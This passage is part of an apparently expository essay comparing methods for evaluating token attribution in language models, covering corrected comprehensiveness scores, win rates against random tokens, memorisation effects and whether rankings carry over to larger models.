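For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a target of 0.3, $\alpha$ is about 2.75 and the new scores are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.00. The order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. The paper repeats the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the curve.

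The table shows the effect on Soft-NS for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are comparable only in how they rank the methods. Value zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the network. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
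| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

With the correction, random scores fall from second place to last, attention rises from seventh to first, and value zeroing rises from last to second.

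Corrected comprehensiveness still doesn't separate methods from chance very well. With Mistral-7B on single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first of the nine methods compared. Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and dataset using these same evaluation scores.

ReAGent's average corrected comprehensiveness was close to that of random scores (0.761 against 0.779 for Llama, and 0.502 against 0.499 for Mistral). On sufficiency, it beat random scores but trailed every other method. To save time, Huang and Chan allowed it at most 32 steps, far fewer than it normally needs. They didn't test Noiser. The large leads of ReAGent and Noiser come from tests that can reward a method for the size of its scores, so I would not rely on them until someone repeats the comparison with the correction and ReAGent's full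 settings. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) still uses the soft tests for its main results, although it reports the same ranking of methods with other tests, including retraining.

### Does an explanation beat random words?

ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, also controls how much text remains. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label. They measure how much of the prediction survives:

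$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In their example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for a short film review, 0.50 for an empty input and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. Those two words preserve 0.22 of the review's 0.28 increase over the empty input, or 79%. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of two words. The win rate is the percentage of those sets that preserve less of the increase than the explanation's words do, and randomly chosen words would average 50%.

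The table shows win rates for attention-based explanations, with deletion before the slash and replacement after it.

| Model | Review sentences | Full reviews | Does one sentence follow from another? | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
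| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Most differences between deletion and replacement are small, with a median of about 3 points, but a few are very large. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same explanations beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and changing the intervention moved 5 of the 28 results across that threshold.

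When tokens were deleted, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of which used gradients. In some of those 14, the gradient ranked "a" above words like "gorgeous". GPT-2's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% when tokens were replaced with an "unknown" marker. This fits the earlier evidence that networks handle masks badly unless they have trained on them. GPT-2's win rate on review sentences also varied with the prompt, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the same request.

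A high win rate is still limited evidence. Random sets contain many words like "the" and "of", so a method that always picked rare words would probably beat them without using the model. Image tests use an edge filter as a baseline that ignores the model, but ICE has no equivalent.

ICE's LLM experiments also left out perturbation-based explanations. Basu and Chakraborty did test LIME on BERT, a much smaller model. For single review sentences, LIME's explanations preserved more of the prediction than any other method's (0.617, against 0.394 for the gradient). They preserved much less for full reviews (0.182, against 0.519 for the gradient), perhaps because LIME had too few samples for the longer texts.

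### When the model already knows the answer

An LLM asked where Beyoncé was born may answer "Houston" without being given a biography. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that models' ability to write plausible text from memory limits comprehensiveness for every method it tested. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unreliable for LLMs. They add that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, which changes the output for a reason unrelated to the missing evidence.

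Their conclusion seems too strong. If the answer stays the same without the biography, the user has learned that the model didn't need it. The test can't show whether the model used the biography when it was there and its memory only when it wasn't. The same ambiguity arises with two clumps of bamboo. Activation patching may help resolve it if the user has access to the model's hidden layers.

### From small open models to those of late 2026

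Most models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Even *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, applied MExGen to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest models in use at the end of 2026 are far more capable, and outsiders usually can't see their hidden layers. They often reason at length or use tools before they answer, so the text that influenced an answer may include much more than the user's prompt.

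Rankings of explanation methods probably won't carry over to large language models. In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test, attention ranked sixth of nine methods on average for Llama-3.1-8B but first of eight for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The need to control for the amount of text should carry over, since it follows from how the tests work. Basu and Chakraborty also provide some direct evidence. They removed steps from the written reasoning of ten larger models on six tasks. Ordinary comprehensiveness and the comparison with random steps gave different verdicts in 44% of cases, and comprehensiveness gave the favourable one in 92% of those. These experiments tested reasoning steps, not parts of the prompt, and Basu and Chakraborty call their work on reasoning preliminary.

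Access to the model limits the choice of method more than any ranking does. Gradients, attention and Noiser require access to the model's internals, and ReAGent requires token probabilities. Dropping sentences from the prompt requires only the text of the answer. The shortened prompt is often still an ordinary one, so this method may suffer less from the out-of-distribution problem than grey patches do. By the criterion in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it would still be valid only if the model's training covered such omissions. Because answers vary between runs, the user should also run the unaltered prompt several times and take a sentence's effect seriously only if it exceeds the variation between those runs.
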